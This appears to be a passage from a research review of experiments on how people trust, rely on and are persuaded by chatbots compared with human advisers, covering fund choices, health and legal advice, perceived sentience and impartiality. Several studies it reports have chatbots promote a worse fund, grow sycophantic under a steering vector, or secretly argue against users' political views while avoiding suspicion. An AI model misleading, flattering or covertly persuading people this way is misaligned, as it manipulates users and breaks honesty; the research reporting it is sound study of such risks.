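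Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, compared the influence of a chatbot with that of human advisers. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell by almost 30 points. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports this as a fall from 64% to 34% and gives the sample as 3,700. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund also shifted choices towards it, but significantly less than the chatbot did. Participants who followed the chatbot to the worse fund were over-relying on it, because no attitude to risk could make that fund the sensible choice.

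The chatbot in the fund experiment had a recommendation to push, while ChatGPT in the donation experiment had none and largely went along with the user. This may be why the AI was more persuasive than people in one experiment but not the other. Because the AI and the human advisers wrote different things, neither result shows whether participants responded to what the AI wrote or to knowing it was an AI. To find out, researchers have to keep the behaviour or the advice the same and change only who it appears to come from.

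### Identical behaviour under different labels

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments, each with 52 to 113 participants after exclusions. In the basic version, participants watched an agent decide which of two images of random black and white dots contained a faint striped pattern. They then rated from 0 to 100 how confident the agent seemed. The researchers introduced the agent as either another person or a robot. They generated both agents' choices and response times from the same formulas, so the person and the robot were equally accurate and fast.

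Participants nevertheless rated the robot as more confident than the person (54 against 46 on average). The gap remained when both agents responded with machine-like speed and regularity (64 against 52), and when the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a computer algorithm (57 against 48). It was smaller when the agents answered general knowledge questions about which of two countries had the larger population (63 against 59). In all four experiments, participants also rated the machine as more trustworthy and more competent than the person.

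Participants in these experiments saw only which option an agent chose and how long it took. The agents never wrote or said anything, though press coverage can give the impression that the research was about chatbots' answers. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, for example, mentions "smooth-talking AI" in its headline. It also suggests that people may trust AI more because it lacks emotion and visible cues, but the human agents had no visible face or audible voice either, so a lack of such cues can't explain why the machines seemed more confident.

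A better explanation is that participants expected the machines to be more accurate. In the first experiment, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed as participants watched the agents. There was no overall gap when the agents named the emotion on a face, which people may not expect machines to do well. But in that task, participants who watched the human first, and sometimes found the human's choices surprising, judged the algorithm to be more confident, while those who watched the algorithm first judged the human to be more confident.

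Colombatto and Fleming then tested the explanation by giving participants different expectations of two algorithms. Participants first watched both algorithms make choices, learning after each choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. In the next phase both were right 65% of the time and participants got no feedback, but they still rated the algorithm with the better record as more confident (59 against 55) and more trustworthy. This shows that a belief about accuracy can change how people interpret identical behaviour. Because the experiment compared two algorithms, it doesn't prove that such beliefs account for the whole gap between machines and people.

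One of the seven experiments measured how much people relied on the advice. Its 52 participants looked for the striped pattern themselves, saw an adviser's choice and could then change their own. When the adviser disagreed with them, participants switched about 30% of the time. The odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm instead of a person, so the label affected what people did as well as what they said.

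Even so, this is not clear evidence of over-reliance on AI. The researchers matched the advisers' accuracy to that of the participants, so when the two disagreed, the adviser was right about half the time. A participant with no other clue would have scored about the same by always switching to the adviser's answer as by never switching. Participants were wrong to treat two equally accurate advisers so differently, but they may have trusted the person too little rather than the algorithm too much.

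With health advice, the label had the opposite effect. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults fictional conversations in which someone asked about eggs and cholesterol, chest discomfort, or freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The researchers attributed the advice to a registered nurse, to an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or to ChatGPT. The advice was the same for every source, Landrum told Dolan (2026) in *People trust human nurses more than AI*. In the cholesterol and chest discomfort cases, participants rated its credibility at 3.53 out of 5 when it came from the nurse, 3.21 when it came from ChatGPT and 3.13 when it came from the AI nurse. They also agreed more strongly that the patient should follow the nurse's advice.

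Prior beliefs can explain this result too. Participants rated the human nurse's competence at 5.6 out of 7 and that of both AI sources at just under 5. Describing an AI as a medical specialist did not make it seem more competent, perhaps because participants already knew ChatGPT and had never heard of the AI nurse. In an exploratory analysis, people who were more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, although the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not extend to ChatGPT. If further studies confirm this correlation, people who distrust doctors may be especially open to medical advice from a specialised AI.

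The content of the advice mattered at least as much as its source. Landrum and colleagues gave half the participants advice that fitted common expectations and the other half advice that was accurate but surprising, such as eating full-fat dairy and cutting carbohydrates to lower cholesterol. Participants rated whether the patient should follow the advice on a four-point scale. Surprising advice scored 0.28 lower, while changing the source from the nurse to an AI lowered the score by only about 0.15. Surprise lowered scores more for advice about chest discomfort than for advice about diet. People may therefore reject correct advice because it sounds wrong, whether it comes from a nurse or an AI.

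The researchers had also predicted that participants would see less political bias in the AI's advice on egg freezing than in the nurse's, but they found no difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people automatically regard a machine as more impartial than a person, because the typical participant saw no political bias in the advice.

### When nobody knows who wrote the advice

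In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) hid the source of legal advice to test how people respond to the writing alone. They showed 100 people living in the UK 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, each with an answer. For each participant, ChatGPT-4o had written nine of the answers and lawyers with expertise in the subject had written the other nine. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

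Participants who did not know the source rated ChatGPT's answers 7.23 on average and the lawyers' answers 6.74. Participants who did know rated them 7.42 and 7.30, which was not a significant difference. In a second experiment, 78 new participants who were not told the source also preferred ChatGPT's answers, though by a smaller margin (7.08 against 6.82). Knowing that a lawyer had written an answer seems to have made up for whatever people liked less about the text, but the statistical evidence that labelling changed the gap is weak. Labelling an answer as AI-written did not lower its rating.

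People in the hidden-source groups could have recognised ChatGPT's style and preferred it for that reason. To check, Schneiders and colleagues asked another 110 people to judge who had written each answer. Their judgements were equivalent to picking out the lawyer's answer from a pair 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is only slightly better than chance, so most of the preference probably came from the writing itself. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (124 words on average against 170) but scored as harder to read, and the researchers suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

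The preference for ChatGPT does not by itself show over-trust, because nobody checked whether the answers were correct. But some of the answers conflict. In one case, a council had refused someone permission for a metal fence and insisted on timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits does not need planning permission, and that restrictions on its material and colour apply only in special cases such as conservation areas. If the lawyer was right and no special case applied, anyone who followed ChatGPT's advice would have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

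### Why the results differ

| Study | Human adviser | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | Another participant | Ratings of the adviser | AI higher |
| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | Another participant | Money donated | No significant difference |
| Musso | A person | Use of advice when investing | About equal |
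| Greubel and colleagues | Adviser with an incentive to promote a fund | Choice of fund | AI moved choices more |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Another participant | Switching after a disagreement | More switching to AI |
| Schneiders and colleagues | Lawyer, source hidden | Confidence in acting on the advice | AI higher |
| Schneiders and colleagues | Lawyer, source labelled | Confidence in acting on the advice | No significant difference |
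| Landrum and colleagues | Nurse | Credibility of identical advice | Nurse higher |

When participants knew the source, they rated AI most favourably against anonymous strangers and least favourably against a nurse, with lawyers in between. We would expect this if people judge advisers by how much they think they know. It is sensible to rate ChatGPT above a random stranger on the work of a malaria charity, and nobody would call it over-trust to rate an encyclopaedia above one. A finding that people trust AI "more than humans" therefore means little until we know who the humans were.

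The subject of the advice matters for the same reason, since people expect machines to be better at spotting patterns than at reading faces. The experiments can't fully separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the human adviser, because the two usually changed together. For example, no study in the table asked a nurse to look for striped patterns or a stranger to advise on chest pain.

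People's ratings of an adviser and their behaviour can diverge even when the adviser and the subject stay the same, because advice can change what someone does only if it recommends something they were not already going to do. ChatGPT rarely gave such advice in the donation experiment, but the chatbot that promoted the worse fund gave it to everyone who would otherwise have chosen correctly. In the advice-taking experiment by Colombatto and Fleming, trust in an adviser correlated at 0.50 with willingness to switch to that adviser's answer. Trust therefore goes with reliance in some settings, but the donation and investment results show that one cannot safely be inferred from the other.

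*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports an experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks that compared financial advice produced by a human and an AI together with advice from an AI alone. Involving a human made the advice more persuasive, which HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025) attributes to people feeling more comfortable with a decision when a human has taken part. If that comfort comes from the human's presence and not from any checking the human does, it would make customers more willing to follow bad AI advice as well as good.

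## Experiments on perceived sentience

Experiments on factual questions have found no sign that people follow advice more readily from a chatbot that seems to have feelings, as they might if a human had taken part. People who see more consciousness in ChatGPT say they trust it more, but they don't follow its advice more often. Presenting chatbots as companions, or making them more humanlike, has not raised reliance overall either. There is less evidence on personal advice, but in one large trial that included personal conversations, people reported relying slightly more on a chatbot that simulated emotion.

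### Seeing a mind in ChatGPT and following its advice

Colombatto and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific in the summer of 2024 and analysed data from 410 of them. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia or Germany, had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen. The advice really came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

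Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and then its capacity for 20 mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. About half gave their ratings before the quiz and the rest afterwards.

Participants got 62.7% of the questions right before seeing any advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. The advice differed from their answers on 39% of questions, and they switched in 58% of those cases. Afterwards they scored 63.1%, so switching barely changed their accuracy. The real ChatGPT would have done much better on such questions, so their willingness to switch was reasonable given what the researchers had told them.

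Participants who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT did not switch more often. The correlation was −0.10, so if anything they switched slightly less. A weak correlation like this might mean that there is no link or that the study was too small to find one. To tell these apart, the researchers used the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is a link / probability of the data if there is no link

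A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if there is a link as if there isn't, and a factor of 0.1 means the reverse. Colombatto and colleagues first tested for a link in either direction and got 0.47, so the data were about twice as likely without a link. They had decided to treat anything between 0.3 and 3 as inconclusive. After the first 200 participants, they kept adding more to try to get a conclusive result, but the factor was still in that range when they reached their limit of 500 participants before exclusions.

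They then tested only for a positive link, which the theory of over-trust predicts, and got a Bayes factor of 0.02. This means the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no link as if people who saw more consciousness switched more. The two factors differ so much because the observed correlation was slightly negative, which fits a weak negative link quite well but a positive one badly. The second factor also depends on the researchers' prior assumption that every correlation from 0 to 1 was equally likely, so it is strong evidence against a sizeable positive link but much weaker evidence against a tiny one. If a positive link exists, they estimate that the correlation is very probably below 0.06.

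On average, participants rated ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Those who rated it as more intelligent switched considerably more often, while those who gave it higher ratings for experience switched somewhat less often. The result for experience only just reached significance in the conventional test (p = 0.042), though the Bayesian analysis supported it more firmly.

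This may explain why consciousness ratings predicted so little. They rose with both kinds of rating, though more with experience, so part of what people mean by consciousness is associated with accepting advice and part with rejecting it. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take knowledge and memory as signs of accuracy, but see an emotional system as volatile or biased. If so, people did not reason that a chatbot with feelings would care about them and therefore advise them well, at least on factual questions such as the population of Colombia.

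Consciousness ratings did correlate with participants' stated trust in ChatGPT's advice in general (0.25, with overwhelming Bayesian evidence for the link), but the correlation with stated trust in its advice on the quiz was only 0.11. People who reported more trust also switched more (a correlation of 0.58 for trust on the quiz and 0.41 for general trust). A survey that asked only about general trust would have supported the theory that perceived sentience leads to over-trust, but participants' behaviour did not support it.

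The study measured beliefs without changing them, so it can't show that seeing feelings in a chatbot makes people more cautious. Participants who often used companion apps such as Replika saw more consciousness in ChatGPT and also switched less, but whatever draws people to those apps might explain both. The study also measured belief in consciousness with only one question, and few participants believed firmly. Half answered 6 or lower out of 100.

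The task also limits the result, because comparing two populations doesn't require a sympathetic adviser. Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that an adviser's capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health.

### Presenting chatbots as companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed people's beliefs with short videos. They randomly assigned 470 Americans without a background in computing to watch one of three videos or none. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and account of how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions.

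Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, using a seven-point scale. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average of 2.15 for emotional capacities, compared with 1.62 in the other groups, and 5.00 for cognitive capacities, compared with 4.47. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had generalized beyond what it said.

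The same viewers reported less trust in the models' output than people who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). In the population quiz, by contrast, people who attributed more consciousness to chatbots reported more trust. That correlation may therefore reflect a general enthusiasm for AI, which would raise both ratings, rather than an effect of believing that a chatbot has a mind.

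Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the videos to 604 new participants and tested how much they relied on a chatbot's answers. They screened out anyone who used language models more than twice a week. Participants answered eight difficult questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with the help of written answers from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. According to one, people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, the Jamaican government had completely banned diving there, and licensed companies offered tours.

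The videos again changed what people believed about language models, but made no significant difference to overall reliance. Participants agreed with Theta on 77% of questions after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video. They could have relied on it less, since they gave the right answer only 25% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some may already have held the same mistaken belief, however.

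The machine video did make people react more strongly to contradictions. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones. Among those who had watched the machine video, the figures were 87% and 57%. This extra caution didn't help them score better in this experiment, because Theta's verdict was right just as often when its explanation contradicted itself. In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign that something is wrong.

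Participants who rated language models higher on cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often, but ratings of emotional capacities made no detectable difference. Colombatto and colleagues also found that perceived intelligence went with more reliance, but in their study perceived experience went with less. The comparison is rough because the second study's emotional capacities were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, rather than feelings such as pleasure or pain.

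The experiment could also have missed a small effect of the companion video. Each extra point on the cognitive scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. If perceiving more intelligence makes people more likely to agree, the half-point rise that the companion video produced in the first study should increase agreement by about one and a half percentage points. The margin of error for each group was about five percentage points.

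### Making chatbots more humanlike or warmer

Changing how a chatbot behaves might have a stronger effect than showing people a video about it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. In a questionnaire, 75% rated the chatbot towards the conscious end of the scale. But when participants explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. Participants more often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

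The researchers used these comments to design four versions of the chatbot, with or without a humanlike style and with or without a sociable manner. They randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to talk to one version. Chatbots with the humanlike style had a name such as Alex, a picture of a person, an informal tone and uneven response times. Those with the sociable manner expressed warmth and empathy and asked friendly questions. Participants rated the version with both as more humanlike than the version with neither, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, but not as significantly more conscious, intelligent or competent.

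The researchers measured trust through behaviour by having participants play a game for real money. Each participant received 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. If a participant sent 50 points, for example, the chatbot received 150, and the participant made a profit only if it returned more than 50.

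Participants entrusted almost exactly as much money to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (Cohen's d = 0.002). Statistical tests ruled out a difference larger than 0.2, which researchers usually call small. The Bayes factors favoured no difference by between 12 and 35 to 1, depending on which versions the researchers compared. People wrote more messages to the most humanlike version, so the design did affect how they used it.

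This result is strong evidence about friendliness and emojis, but weaker evidence about sentience. The researchers told the chatbot not to claim human characteristics such as emotions, and the more humanlike versions did not seem more conscious. The game also measured a different kind of trust from trust in advice. The researchers told participants that the chatbot aimed to maximise its own points, so someone might expect it to keep the money but still believe its answer about cholesterol.

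The average may hide opposite effects in different countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in more humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with the humanlike style but not the sociable manner. But each country had only about 100 people per version, and the researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested the effect of warmth in a chatbot that disputed expert advice in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city planning to build flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget, talked to a chatbot that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

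All versions of the chatbot used the same arguments. The warm versions added emojis and praise, such as "Great question". The personalised versions explained the arguments using the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The plain version did neither and was the most persuasive. More than half of the people who talked to it lost confidence in the experts. Adding warmth or personalisation alone reduced the average loss of confidence by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Adding both made the chatbot about as persuasive as the plain version.

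Neither feature detectably changed people's trust in the chatbot or their final decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it, so the switches were not just indecision. The budget question had no correct answer, so switching was not necessarily over-reliance. But the results show that a chatbot can talk many people out of following expert advice without being warm or seeming to know them.

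Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain chatbot may have seemed cold but competent, though they did not test this. Their trust ratings offer some support, since people who trusted the chatbot's competence lost more confidence in the experts, while people who trusted it emotionally lost less. This resembles the contrast between intelligence and experience in the population quiz. However, the two kinds of trust were so closely correlated (about 0.77) that an analysis including both could easily give them opposite signs by chance.

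Praise and emojis are also a superficial form of warmth, whereas training a model to be warm can change the substance of its answers as well as their tone.

### Claims of feeling and personal advice

None of these experiments had a chatbot claim to have feelings. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing sentience itself. Its four experiments, with 2,702 participants, described an AI as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient led participants to see more of a mind in it and to show more moral concern for AI. The experiments also measured how threatening participants found AI and which policies they supported, but the main outcomes did not include trust or advice-taking.

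Their results reveal a difficulty with testing advice-taking in this way. Calling an AI sentient made people credit it with more thought as well as more feeling. If people follow an adviser more when it seems intelligent and less when it seems emotional, the two effects could cancel out, and calling the AI sentient would appear to make no difference.

Changing what the chatbot writes may make it easier to separate the two. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (Kang and Kim, 2026) summarises an earlier survey in which 123 South Korean adults rated how conscious an AI seemed in 99 passages of its writing. The AI seemed more conscious when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, and displays of knowledge mattered less. An experimenter could therefore add self-reflection and emotion to advice without changing its facts. The effect might vary from person to person, because some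 features made the AI seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes fairly close to testing perceived sentience. The researchers made Meta's Llama-3.1-70B more or less friendly by applying a steering vector at different strengths. A steering vector is a list of numbers that is added to a language model's internal activity to push it towards a certain behaviour, or subtracted to push it away. At the friendly end, the model joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had life experiences and took an interest in the user, while at the other end it was cold and formal.

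The researchers enrolled 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each to one version of the model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and the other half debated government policy. The table gives the average differences between groups, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Friendly versions compared with cold ones | Personal topics compared with political ones |
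| --- | --- | --- |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 | +5.4 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

The friendly versions made AI seem more conscious and also increased reliance on it, as the sentience theory predicts. But the increase was small and only just significant (p = 0.042). Reliance was self-reported, as the average of people's responses to two statements. One was about having used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week, and the other was about wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions. Only the first is about following advice, and nobody assessed whether the advice was good.

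Perceived sentience may not have caused the rise. The steering also made the model more sycophantic, so people may have acted on the advice because it supported what they already wanted to do. On standard tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the friendliest, although both settings were slightly more extreme than those in the trial. People's attachment to the chatbot, which in this study included reliance, also peaked with moderately friendly versions. Their belief that AI is really conscious kept rising as the model became friendlier. If that belief were the main reason people relied on the chatbot, reliance should have kept rising too.

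The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed personal matters reported 7.2 points more reliance than those who discussed politics in the first week and 10.1 points more in the fourth, even though they found the conversations less helpful on average. Some of this gap is to be expected, because talking about a quarrel at home produces more advice to act on than debating government policy. Even so, experiments that use factual quizzes leave out a kind of conversation in which people report relying on chatbots more.

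Short experiments may also miss beliefs that change slowly. After four weeks, people who had used the friendly versions scored 4.9 points higher on belief that AI is really conscious than people who had used the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues found no such difference in a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the model once and answered the same questions about a month later. A four-minute chat about food may be too short to persuade anyone that a chatbot is conscious.

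People seem willing to ask chatbots for advice, though this doesn't mean they rely on the answers. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants who had spent a week asking a chatbot for advice felt more comfortable consulting one than a friend, an expert or an acquaintance. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations for friends and experts and twice that for acquaintances. Personalising the chatbot's answers did not change how comfortable people felt asking it.

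Perceived feelings may matter more for personal advice, because a person in distress may want an adviser who knows what distress is like. *Collective Voice* (2025) describes a chatbot for people recovering from eating disorders, with the persona of someone who had recovered. One participant felt more able to lean on the chatbot because it had "actually gone through it", but trusted it less for expert information. Some participants trusted it less when its account of recovery seemed shallow. These are a few people's impressions from a qualitative study, but they fit the experiments, where emotional trust also did not carry over into trust in facts.

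That separation may be harder to maintain in a crisis. A participant who was anxious and unable to stop bingeing found the same persona more comforting than the alternative, and someone in that state may not separate comfort from instructions about what to eat. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes 19 people whose chatbot conversations had become delusional. All of them treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed a strong bond with it. Because all 19 saw the chatbot as sentient, the logs cannot show whether that belief made them more trusting.

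## Experiments on perceived impartiality

People find a chatbot less persuasive after reading that it favours the political party they oppose, so chatbots' influence depends partly on seeming impartial. Telling people that somebody profits from a chatbot's advice has had no clear effect. People confide more readily in an adviser they don't expect to judge them, but the experiments on this mostly measured which adviser people chose and what they told it, not whether they followed its advice.

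### No side

Four experiments found that people were more receptive to arguments against their own views when they thought AI had written them. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes the experiments, by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, which had 2,061 participants in total. Each participant read a message that opposed their position on a policy. Someone in favour of vaccines, for example, read a case against vaccination. The researchers wrote the messages themselves but told some participants that a person had written them and others that AI had. In one experiment, participants who thought the author was AI were also more willing to share the message and look for more information, and in another they felt less hostile towards the other side.

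Participants thought AI was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than a human author. Any of these beliefs could make someone more receptive, so we can't tell from the experiments how much perceived impartiality contributed. Tormala stresses that the research did not depend on whether the messages were accurate, so the same openness could help misinformation spread.

People can be willing to listen to an argument without accepting it, and Lu and her colleagues found only preliminary evidence that the AI label changed people's attitudes. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports a more direct test. Its AI-written messages moved participants' views of various policies by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Those labelled as AI-written moved views about one point less than those labelled as human-written, which was not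 a statistically significant difference, even though around nine in ten participants believed the label they saw. The AI label may help mainly with messages people disagree with, because those are the ones that make readers suspect a human author's motives.

Text can also seem objective because of how it is written. In separate research that Walsh describes, Robb Willer and colleagues did not tell participants who had written each message. Participants said the AI-written messages were persuasive because of their logical reasoning and clear facts, and the human-written ones because of their stories and personal experience. Both kinds were about equally persuasive.

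Comparing AI with people changes several of participants' beliefs about the source at once. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, came closer to isolating perceived impartiality by using the same chatbot throughout and changing only what people read about its politics. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs with ChatGPT over three rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

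Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing about bias. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The remaining half read that ChatGPT had learned from material slanted towards the party they opposed (left for Republicans, right for Democrats). Half of this group also saw facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The facts were real in both versions, because Altman has given money to both sides.

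Without a warning, participants' agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 after the longer one, so the longer warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive (margin of error 16% to 40%). The share of participants who completely abandoned the belief dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning made almost no difference.

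Participants who read the longer partisan warning were still paying attention. They wrote more than the others and argued more with ChatGPT, according to an AI model that compared the transcripts. If the economists are right, this resistance made participants less accurate, because ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' answer. It would have protected them from a chatbot arguing for a false answer, but the experiment didn't include one, so it can't show whether the warning made people any better at telling good arguments from bad.

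ChatGPT kept 72% of its persuasive effect even after the longer warning, so most of its influence does not seem to depend on looking neutral. But the warning did not convince everyone that ChatGPT was biased, and some participants who read no warning already thought it was. Perceived neutrality could therefore account for more of ChatGPT's influence than the 28% lost after this warning.

### Balance and disagreement

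A chatbot can be designed to appear impartial by presenting several viewpoints. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which Shreya Dubey and colleagues built Infobot, a chatbot that offered users eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and the other four opposed climate action or called climate change a hoax. Users chose headlines and read a short summary of each article.

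In the first study, the researchers compared 84 Americans who strongly believed in conspiracy theories with 93 who did not. The believers trusted Infobot more, which surprised the researchers. They read about as many mainstream articles as the others did, but spent much less time on them than on the alternative ones. For a second study, the researchers chose 58 people based on their beliefs about climate change, and again the believers trusted the chatbot more.

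The researchers suspect that believers trusted Infobot because it presented their views as equal to mainstream science. The studies don't establish this, because no participants used a chatbot that took a side. If the explanation is right, some of their trust came from a misrepresentation of the evidence. Dubey warns that presenting the two views side by side risks a false equivalence, since scientists do not seriously dispute that the climate is changing.

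Balance seems to make a message only slightly more convincing. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* compared two kinds of corrections to health misinformation. One kind acknowledged an opposing argument before rebutting it, and the other gave only the facts. People agreed slightly more with the corrections that acknowledged the opposing argument, whichever source the researchers named.

People can trust a balanced chatbot more than one that disagrees with them, yet be influenced by it less. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot gave arguments for both sides, another disagreed with whatever the student said, and a third always agreed. Students trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, on a scale that included whether its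 advice seemed objective and free of a "hidden agenda". But 59% of those who talked to it changed their stated position, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the agreeing one.

The balanced chatbot gave students reasons both to keep and to change their opinion, so we would expect fewer changes however much they trusted it. The groups were also small, with 27 to 29 students each, and moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. A third of students changed position even when the chatbot agreed with everything they said, which suggests that many of the changes had little to do with persuasion. Students also trusted this agreeing chatbot more than the disagreeing one, although it was no more impartial.

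Larger experiments confirm that chatbots can change minds while openly disagreeing. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, had 1,035 people talk to chatbots that argued against their most polarised political views, which became less extreme. Zaino, in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, describes a chatbot that Eric So and colleagues at MIT designed to challenge mistaken beliefs about money. It produced a large and lasting change in those beliefs, while an ordinary chatbot did little more than a text box that asked people to reflect on why they held them. People may still regard a chatbot that argues with them as impartial because it seems to have nothing to gain from winning.

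*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a chatbot with a hidden slant changed opinions much less than one that argued openly, contrary to what we would expect if people were easiest to persuade when they suspect nothing. The 3,160 participants first used a chatbot for four weeks so that they would come to trust it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that secretly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever it could do so without raising suspicion. Their opinions shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. In a separate group, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

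The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the chatbot with the hidden slant had to wait for a suitable topic and then be subtle, so participants probably saw far fewer arguments. It still suggests that a chatbot needs to argue at some length to change many minds, even among people with no reason to doubt its neutrality. It is also a reason for caution about the other experiments, most of which measured opinions right after a single conversation that the researchers had set up.

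### No interest in the outcome

The index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues was also a test of whether people discount a chatbot's advice when they know that someone stands to profit from it. The sample of 3,700 includes 1,400 people who played the part of advisers or of the bank, so 2,300 participants actually chose between the funds. Each first decided how much to invest in every one of six periods, and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 units on each purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units on each purchase and took 3%. An investor's final return was

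final value = (payment − purchase charge) × (1 − final fee) × growth

where growth depends only on the index. Someone who invested 100 units each time would keep 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units per payment with Fund A, before growth, and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with Fund B. Someone who invested 45 would keep 39.1 with Fund A and 37.8 with Fund B. Fund B is better for payments of 67 units or more, and Fund A is better for smaller ones. Growth multiplies both results equally, so no movement in the index could make the worse fund come out ahead.

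Some investors talked to a chatbot that the researchers introduced only as an AI adviser. Others talked to one presented as their bank's, and learned that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. The researchers didn't tell them the size of the bonus (£2.50) or which fund would earn it. Investors with human advisers received the same kind of disclosure. The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund, which was 63.7% among those who had no advice.

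| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
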